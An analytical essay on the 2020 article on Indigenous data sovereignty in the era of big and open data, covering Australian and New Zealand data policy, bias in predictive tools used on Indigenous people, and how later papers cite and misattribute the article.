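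Even well-meant restrictions on data can do harm. Rainie and colleagues report that Swedish law has barred the processing of data on ethnicity since the 1970s, so the country cannot provide significant statistics on the health of the Indigenous Sámi. Cormack and Kukutai argue that Māori have a collective right not to be known by the state. The Swedish case is a reason to be careful with that right, because a people missing from official statistics will struggle to prove that the state has neglected it. Cormack and Kukutai also praise Māori health researchers who have used official data for four decades to monitor the government and support legal claims against it.

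The movement opposes locking data away, which is why "restricted" is on Walter's BADDR list. The National Indigenous Times' *New Indigenous housing data review reveals critical information gap* reports that researchers found only 31 accessible datasets on Indigenous housing in Australia. Walter, Kukutai and their colleagues want Indigenous peoples to have more access to data, with more conditions on access for everyone else. The safest way to combine this with public scrutiny would be to give the people described in the data the power to withhold them, and to keep publishing figures on agencies' own performance.

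### Australian policy since 2020

When the article appeared in October 2020, a 2015 federal policy statement already committed Australian agencies to publish non-sensitive data by default. In July 2020, Australian governments and a coalition of Indigenous organisations had also signed the National Agreement on Closing the Gap, which commits all levels of government to share data with Indigenous people at a regional level. According to the National Indigenous Australians Agency's *Submission to the Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* (2025), the agreement recognises data as "a cultural, strategic and economic asset", which is close to the article's own wording. However, access to data gives Indigenous people much less control than a power to refuse its collection or release would.

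The 2020 data-sharing bill became the Data Availability and Transparency Act in 2022. The Act lets federal agencies share data for government services, policy and research, but only with accredited users, so it is not an open data law. Only government bodies and Australian universities can become accredited, which means an Aboriginal health service that wants federal data under the Act must work through one of them.

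The Act has had little effect so far. IDM's *Sharing Law Under Scrutiny as Government Reveals Minimal Uptake* reports eight agreements in the Act's first three years, though agencies also share data by other routes. The Act will expire on 1 April 2027 unless Parliament extends it. Holding Redlich's *The future of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the official review made 15 recommendations and advised keeping the Act with significant amendments. The government was still considering its response in mid-2026, according to the Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Statutory review of the DAT Act*. If Parliament amends the Act, letting Indigenous organisations become accredited would be an obvious improvement.

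The larger change is the National Indigenous Australians Agency's *Framework for Governance of Indigenous Data* (2024), which the government designed with Indigenous partners. It asks federal agencies to work with Indigenous people, build skills, tell people what data they hold and make the data system more inclusive. Agencies began implementing it in January 2025, and the government expects each to write a seven-year plan. The framework is guidance, which is weaker than the accreditation that the article proposed. According to the Australian Government's page on the framework, it will embed the areas where the movement's objectives and the government's align. That wording leaves the government free to keep the final say where they do not.

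The framework's name also matters. In March 2026, the Data Policy Partnership (2026), a forum on Closing the Gap data whose papers the statistics bureau publishes, defined two similar terms in a glossary. "Governance of Indigenous data" means the practices and processes of managing such data, whoever manages it. "Indigenous data governance" is the right of Indigenous peoples to decide autonomously what data others collect and how they use it. An agency could therefore manage Indigenous data very well without ever offering Indigenous peoples that right. Still, the glossary uses Maiam nayri Wingara's definitions and includes CARE and BADDR, which is real progress for a government that had called the movement's definitions "emergent".

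Two Australian agencies have made commitments of different strength on Indigenous data. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Governance of Indigenous Data Framework* (2025) commits the bureau to ensuring that Indigenous knowledge and priorities shape its data. The Department of Health's *Governance of Indigenous Data Implementation Plan Summary* (2026), which followed 18 months of work with a First Nations-led group, goes much further. It promises First Nations people the right to "exercise ownership and control" throughout the life of the data. That promise will be tested when Indigenous representatives object to a data release that the department wants.

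### New Zealand's model

New Zealand has a more detailed plan but similar trouble carrying it out. In *Indigenous data sovereignty—A new take on an old theme* (2023), an essay in *Science*, Kukutai describes the Māori Data Governance Model. Māori experts designed it for public agencies under an agreement between the national forum of tribes and Stats NZ, the statistics office. Under the model, agencies should put Māori information needs ahead of the government's demand for data about Māori deficits, and obtain free, prior and informed consent.

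Kukutai wrote in December 2023 that agencies had yet to implement the model fully, and that without legislation they might do little to change. She contrasts this with Canada, which has a statute on the UN Declaration that First Nations can hold the government to, and where the federal government has funded regional First Nations data centres. Legislation and funding probably help, but they don't guarantee that officials will act, since Canada has not started its work on data sharing.

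### Automated decisions

The article also forecasts that Indigenous people will be overrepresented wherever agencies apply new data technologies. In their chapter for data journalists, Kukutai and Walter explain that if an algorithm's rules target problems that are more common among Indigenous people, the algorithm will target Indigenous people. A tool that flags everyone with three arrests, for example, will flag Indigenous people in proportion to their share of people with three arrests.

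In Australia, such targeting has fallen disproportionately on Aboriginal young people. Under the Suspect Targeting Management Plan, police in New South Wales listed people they thought likely to reoffend, then stopped them in the street and visited their homes. In 2020, the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, which oversees the state's police, reported that about 72% of 429 young people targeted between 2016 and 2018 were Aboriginal or possibly Aboriginal. Aboriginal people make up less than a tenth of that age group in the state. Police stopped using the plan on under-18s in 2023.

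Those numbers fit the forecast, but they are not evidence that automation makes things worse, because police officers chose the targets. The comparison with the general population also does not prove that officers chose unfairly. To test that, the Commission would need to compare Aboriginal young people with other young people who have similar offending histories. The case does show how skewed the records could be as training data for a later algorithm.

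New Zealand's Young Parent Payment is a clearer example of a neutral rule with unequal effects. It supports parents aged 16 to 19, who must take budgeting and parenting courses. Officials use shared data to monitor them and cut their payments if they do not comply. Cormack and Kukutai report that most other people on benefits are not monitored this closely. Māori women account for more than half of teenage pregnancies, while Māori are about a sixth of the population and a somewhat larger share of teenagers. Whether the programme harms Māori overall depends on how many lose money and how many gain from the support.

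Another problem is that prediction tools are trained on what agencies recorded rather than on what happened. Cormack and Kukutai cite Emily Keddell's work on child protection, where models predict whether officials will substantiate a report of abuse. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 children are abused in each of two groups, but officials detect 40 of these cases in the group they watch closely and 20 in the other. A model trained on those records will rate children in the closely watched group as twice as likely to be abused. It will also look accurate in testing, because analysts will test it against the same skewed records.

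Real groups may differ both in how much abuse occurs and in how much of it officials detect, and the records alone cannot separate the two. In New Zealand, Māori made up over 60% of children in foster care in 2017, and 52% of prisoners and 63% of women prisoners in 2020. Government agencies there have used prediction tools for youth unemployment, family violence and reoffending. In 2016 the corrections department announced that it would use the Integrated Data Infrastructure to build risk models covering the entire population. Tools built on such records would very likely select many Māori. But these figures don't show how many people a particular tool selected, what happened to them, or whether the tool was wrong about Māori more often than staff had been.

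Cormack and Kukutai go further, arguing that surveillance will always be racially biased while colonial structures remain. If that were strictly true, no audit or redesign would be worth attempting. The detection problem is a more practical reason for agencies to be cautious. It also supports giving Indigenous people a say before a tool is used, since they are more likely to know which records reflect heavy policing.

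Kukutai's essay also describes a case where Indigenous people built the technology themselves. Te Hiku Media, a small non-profit Māori radio station, made its own speech recognition system to transcribe hundreds of hours of Māori spoken by elders and others, as part of its work to revive the language. It has accused OpenAI and the language-services company Lionbridge of misappropriating Māori language data, which it calls the last frontier of colonisation.

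The dispute extends the argument beyond government records. Speakers who share recordings to keep a language alive have not obviously agreed to let a foreign company build a product from them, and the company may sell that product back to their grandchildren. The station's own system is also good evidence that a community can keep control of its data and still have the technology. But a widely available tool that understands Māori could help people who have never heard of Te Hiku Media. Some Māori speakers may want such a tool from any company that offers it, and the station has no obvious authority to refuse on their behalf.

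## How the article has been cited

Citation counts give a rough idea of how well the article has served Maiam nayri Wingara's plan to "write the canon". On 25 June 2026, the Australian National University's page for the article showed 169 citations in Scopus, a commercial index of academic publications. That is a large number for a conceptual article in a national social policy journal.

Western Sydney University's page for "Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Era of Big Data and Open Data" shows 134 Scopus citations in a copy from 11 March 2026 and 156 in a copy from 30 April. If both counts were current on those days, the article gained a citation about every two days, after averaging one every two weeks since publication. Citations often speed up as an article becomes better known, but a sixfold jump more likely means that the March page showed an old count. Combining these figures with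 older counts to draw a growth curve would therefore be misleading.

The University of Tasmania's page for Walter and colleagues shows 32 citations in Web of Science, another index that covers a different set of publications. This count is even harder to date. Staff last edited the record in March 2021, but the copy dates from September 2025, so the count could come from any time in between. Plotting 32 citations in 2021 and 169 in 2026 on one curve would mix two databases and rely on a guessed date. A sound curve would take the citing works from one database and sort them by year of publication.

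Even a reliable citation total is a poor guide to how people use the article. Scopus counts a citing paper once, whether it discusses the article for three pages or mentions it in passing. None of the university pages separates out the seven authors' citations of their own work, which could matter because the group set out to publish heavily on one subject. The total also leaves out some uses. For example, *Technologies to Operationalize Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2021), a reading list from ELSIhub, an American resource centre on the ethics of genetics research, recommends the article without using it to support any claim.

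### A health service in Western Australia

Haynes, Nelson and colleagues (2025) cite the article three times in one paragraph of *Knowledge + Innovation = Power*. Their paper is a protocol, a research plan that a team publishes before it has results. The research takes place at the South West Aboriginal Medical Service, a health organisation run by the Aboriginal community, with clinics in eight towns and communities across about 40,000 square kilometres.

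The team plans to recruit a panel of about twelve community members to help choose five health priorities and look for ways to measure them that make sense to local people. Workshops will teach panel members and residents how to read population health data and use it to argue for funding. The panel will also advise the service on whether to accept outside research proposals.

The paper cites the article for the definition and purpose of Indigenous data sovereignty. The table compares each citation with the closest statement in the article's abstract.

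| What Haynes and colleagues credit to the article | What Walter and colleagues write in the abstract |
|---|---|
| First Nations peoples must own their data to determine their future and have data that reflect their priorities | Indigenous peoples have a right "to govern the collection, ownership, and application of data" |
| An international movement embodies a sovereign right to regulate, collect, use and own data about Indigenous people, communities, resources and lands | The same right, with no list of what the data cover |
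| The movement arose to secure self-determination and improve wellbeing through access to data and their use | Indigenous data sovereignty can reduce risks and offer "pathways to collective benefits" |

An abstract leaves out most of an article, so none of these differences proves a mistake. But in the first two, a right to govern data becomes ownership of it. Someone who read only Haynes and colleagues would think the article demands outright ownership.

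Hudson, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tried to be more exact in *Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data*, which divides the subject into twelve rights, including rights to use data, refuse certain uses and know who has had access. They do not list a right of ownership. The closest is a right to "possess", which they define as jurisdictional control over how data move and how people query them. A community could exercise this right through an agreement over data stored elsewhere. Under such an agreement, the Western Australian service could probably get most of what it wants from government health records without owning them.

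The second citation fits the article's scope, because Walter and colleagues state the right for Indigenous peoples in general. Haynes and colleagues also cite a paper on COVID-19 data about American Indian and Alaska Native tribes. In the abstract, Walter and colleagues claim that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are overrepresented in data on disadvantage and predict that new technologies will overrepresent them. Citing the article as proof that algorithms already overrepresent them, or that Indigenous peoples everywhere are overrepresented in data on disadvantage, would go beyond these claims. Haynes and colleagues do neither, because they do not cite the article on harm from big data or open data.

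They also don't cite it when they criticise deficit statistics. They argue that standard health indicators focus on deficit and disease and treat wellbeing as individual, whereas First Nations peoples see it as shared. That is very close to Walter's complaint about 5D data, but in that passage they cite a review of tools for measuring the wellbeing of Indigenous children.

The researchers cite the article in their protocol to explain why the project matters. For practical guidance they use the 2018 Canberra communique, which sets out five principles they can check their work against. Indigenous people should control the whole data system, from creation to storage and publication. The data should be contextual and disaggregated, relevant to self-determination, accountable to Indigenous peoples and protective of their interests. The Lowitja Institute, Australia's community-controlled institute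 for Indigenous health research, has built an evaluation toolkit on these principles.

The project exists to put Aboriginal data sovereignty into practice, so its plan for sharing its own data is surprising. With the participants' consent, the researchers will put de-identified data in a public repository, though they may withhold details that could identify someone in a small group. This protects individuals carefully, but the written plan does not mention a collective decision about release, the safeguard that the movement says open data usually lacks. The community panel may well have a say in practice, since it will guide the analysis and the service has its own research governance.

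Gerrard, Godwin and colleagues make the opposite choice in *Working Right Ways in Foot Health With and for First Nations Peoples*, which does not cite the article. They do not make their interview data public, and they give Indigenous data sovereignty as the reason. However, they direct requests for the data to the paper's corresponding author and do not say that a First Nations body decides. Neither data statement, then, clearly gives the community the power to refuse. Whether researchers cite the article therefore does not show how far they have put the idea into practice.

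The Western Australian project could eventually produce useful evidence. It will survey participants before and after the workshops, and ask staff whether the panel's decisions changed what the service did. But it has no comparison service, and it mainly measures skills, confidence, trust in data and changes in policy. Good results would show that a community-controlled service can take charge of its data, but not that doing so makes people healthier, which is closer to the benefit the movement promises.

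### What related papers cite instead

One protocol cannot show how most other citing works use the article. Other recent papers are useful for comparison because they make similar points but cite other sources. The examples here are all free to read and mostly about health, so lawyers and sociologists may have different citation habits.

Several of these papers rely on older work by the same people. Gerrard and colleagues take the BADDR critique from Walter's 2018 essay in Griffith Review. Liddelow-Hunt, Hill and colleagues, in *Decolonising Indigenous Health Research Requires Redefining Sex, Sexuality and Gender*, cite the same essay when they argue that Indigenous people of diverse sexualities and genders need data about their communities to defend their rights. The problem they describe is mostly a lack of data. They write that no evidence about these communities exists for many health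 topics, which leads to gaps in funding and clinical guidelines.

*‘Activating Indigenous ways’*, a 2025 study of how governments and others commission evaluations of Indigenous health programs, takes its definition of Indigenous data sovereignty from the 2018 briefing paper: the right to determine how people collect, access, analyse, interpret, manage, share and reuse data. This definition does not include ownership. Two Australian health papers from the same year therefore present different versions of the right, largely because they cite different documents from the movement.

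The preference for other works extends to open data, the article's own subject. *Promoting self-determined Indigenous data governance in Canada* is a 2026 paper on the Métis, one of Canada's three constitutionally recognised Indigenous peoples. For its point on open data, it cites a Statistics Canada report and a chapter from *Indigenous Statistics*, a 2025 book that Walter, Kukutai and two colleagues edited. The paper's reference list includes six works that Kukutai wrote or co-wrote, among them the 2019 handbook chapter and her essay in *Science*, but not the article. The paper depends heavily on this group of scholars, but measuring their influence by the article's citations would leave it out.

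The Métis paper also comes closer than the others to disagreeing with the movement's usual emphasis. It contrasts OCAP, which it describes as calling for strict ownership and control, with Métis principles that put relationships, respect and reciprocity first. It suggests that storing their own data may not be practical for Métis nations at present, because this requires money, software and specialist staff. It argues that taking part in every stage of research could benefit them just as much as owning and controlling the data.

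That is a serious challenge to anyone who treats ownership as essential, as Haynes and colleagues do, but less of one to Walter and colleagues' definition, since a people could govern its data by choosing someone else to store it. The paper also argues that Canadian work on data sovereignty mostly reflects a First Nations perspective and overlooks the Métis. If a framework transfers so imperfectly between peoples in one country, researchers elsewhere should be cautious about applying Australian evidence to their own cases.

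*AI ethics through a decolonial lens*, a 2026 paper, takes the 5D critique from Walter's 2016 chapter and does not cite the article, even though the article's forecast about new data technologies might seem relevant to writers on AI. The chapter is a reasonable source on what official statistics record about Indigenous Australians, but a weaker one on what happens when an agency uses those statistics to decide whom to investigate, which is the subject of the forecast. One paper does not show that AI researchers in general have overlooked the article, and the forecast would give them a hypothesis to test more than a result to build on.

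### Two works called "Walter et al., 2021"

Walter is the first author of the article and the first editor of the Routledge book, so a citation to "Walter et al., 2021" could mean either. Hudson and colleagues use "Walter et al." for the book and cite it for the aim of giving Indigenous peoples more control over their data. *Technological Perspective on Digital Sovereignty* (2024), a study in German, also uses "Walter et al., 2021" for a book about Indigenous data governance. Neither citation is an error, but anyone who counted search results for the short form would credit the article with citations that belong to the book.

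Checking the year does not reliably solve this. Haynes and colleagues and ELSIhub both date the article to 2020, when it went online, but give the volume and pages of the 2021 issue. *‘Activating Indigenous ways’* also dates the book to 2020. Only the full reference shows which work is cited. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026), for example, cites a chapter on the role of universities and names all four editors of the book.

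*‘Activating Indigenous ways’* contains one clear misattribution. Its reference list cites a chapter on Closing the Gap and includes Walter, Carroll and Kukutai among its authors. Routledge's contents list gives Lovett, Jones and Maher as the chapter's authors and the other three as the book's editors. A reference manager probably merged the two lists of names. The mistake is minor, but it credits Kukutai with writing an Australian policy analysis that she only helped to edit. Haynes and colleagues' reference list mistakenly lists Maiam nayri Wingara as a person, "Wingara MN".

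Hudson and colleagues describe the movement as emphasising rights "to govern the collection, ownership, and application" of data, which matches the article's abstract word for word, and they give no source for that sentence. They may not have borrowed it, because people in the movement had been writing together for years and the phrase was probably in common use before the article appeared. Writers may therefore credit the article with a definition it only repeated, while others use the same definition without adding to its citation count.

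Claims about the article's influence on policy need the same caution. Governments signed the National Agreement on Closing the Gap, which includes a commitment to share data, three months before the article went online. The published article cannot have shaped that commitment, although its authors' earlier work might have. The statistics bureau credits BADDR to Walter's 2018 work. Showing that the article itself influenced policy would require a later government document that cites it for a particular decision, or an official who can explain what it changed.
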